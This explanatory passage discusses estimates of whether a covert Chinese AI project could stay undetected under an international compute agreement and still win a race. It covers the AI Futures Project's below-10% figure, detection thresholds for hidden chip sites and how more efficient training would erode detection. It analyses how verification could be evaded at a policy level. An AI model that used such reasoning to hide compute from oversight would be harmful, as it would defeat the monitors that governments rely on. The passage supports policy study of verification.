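The AI Futures Project is less worried because it asks whether a secret project could overtake the open ones, which would have far more chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert Chinese project in the scenario would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win.

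This estimate covers both staying undetected and moving fast enough, so it shouldn't be read as a detection probability above 90%. For example, if a project had a 50% chance of staying undetected, and an undetected project had a 20% chance of moving fast enough, the chance of both would be 10%. The estimate also assumes that China tries such a project, so it can't serve as a prior for whether China would. One reader of the group's blog objected that slowing the United States might be reason enough for China to sign the deal and cheat, even if its own project never won.

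The estimate also depends on the strength of the deal. Alexander explains that the scenario's American government makes only good choices, and the project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 3 to 15%. The detection estimates rely on the deal's inspections, so an analyst shouldn't apply them to a weaker agreement that lacks those inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think satellites and other methods would find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. If a state did try, they say nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. This can be consistent with the AI Futures Project's view, because a site with 50,000 chips could break a low threshold and still be far too small to win a race.

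Both expect hiding to become easier as developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips. Alexander writes that deals of this kind become impossible once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could secretly run very powerful systems. A detection probability measured in the agreement's first year would then overstate the chance of detection a few years later, even if the monitors were working just as well.
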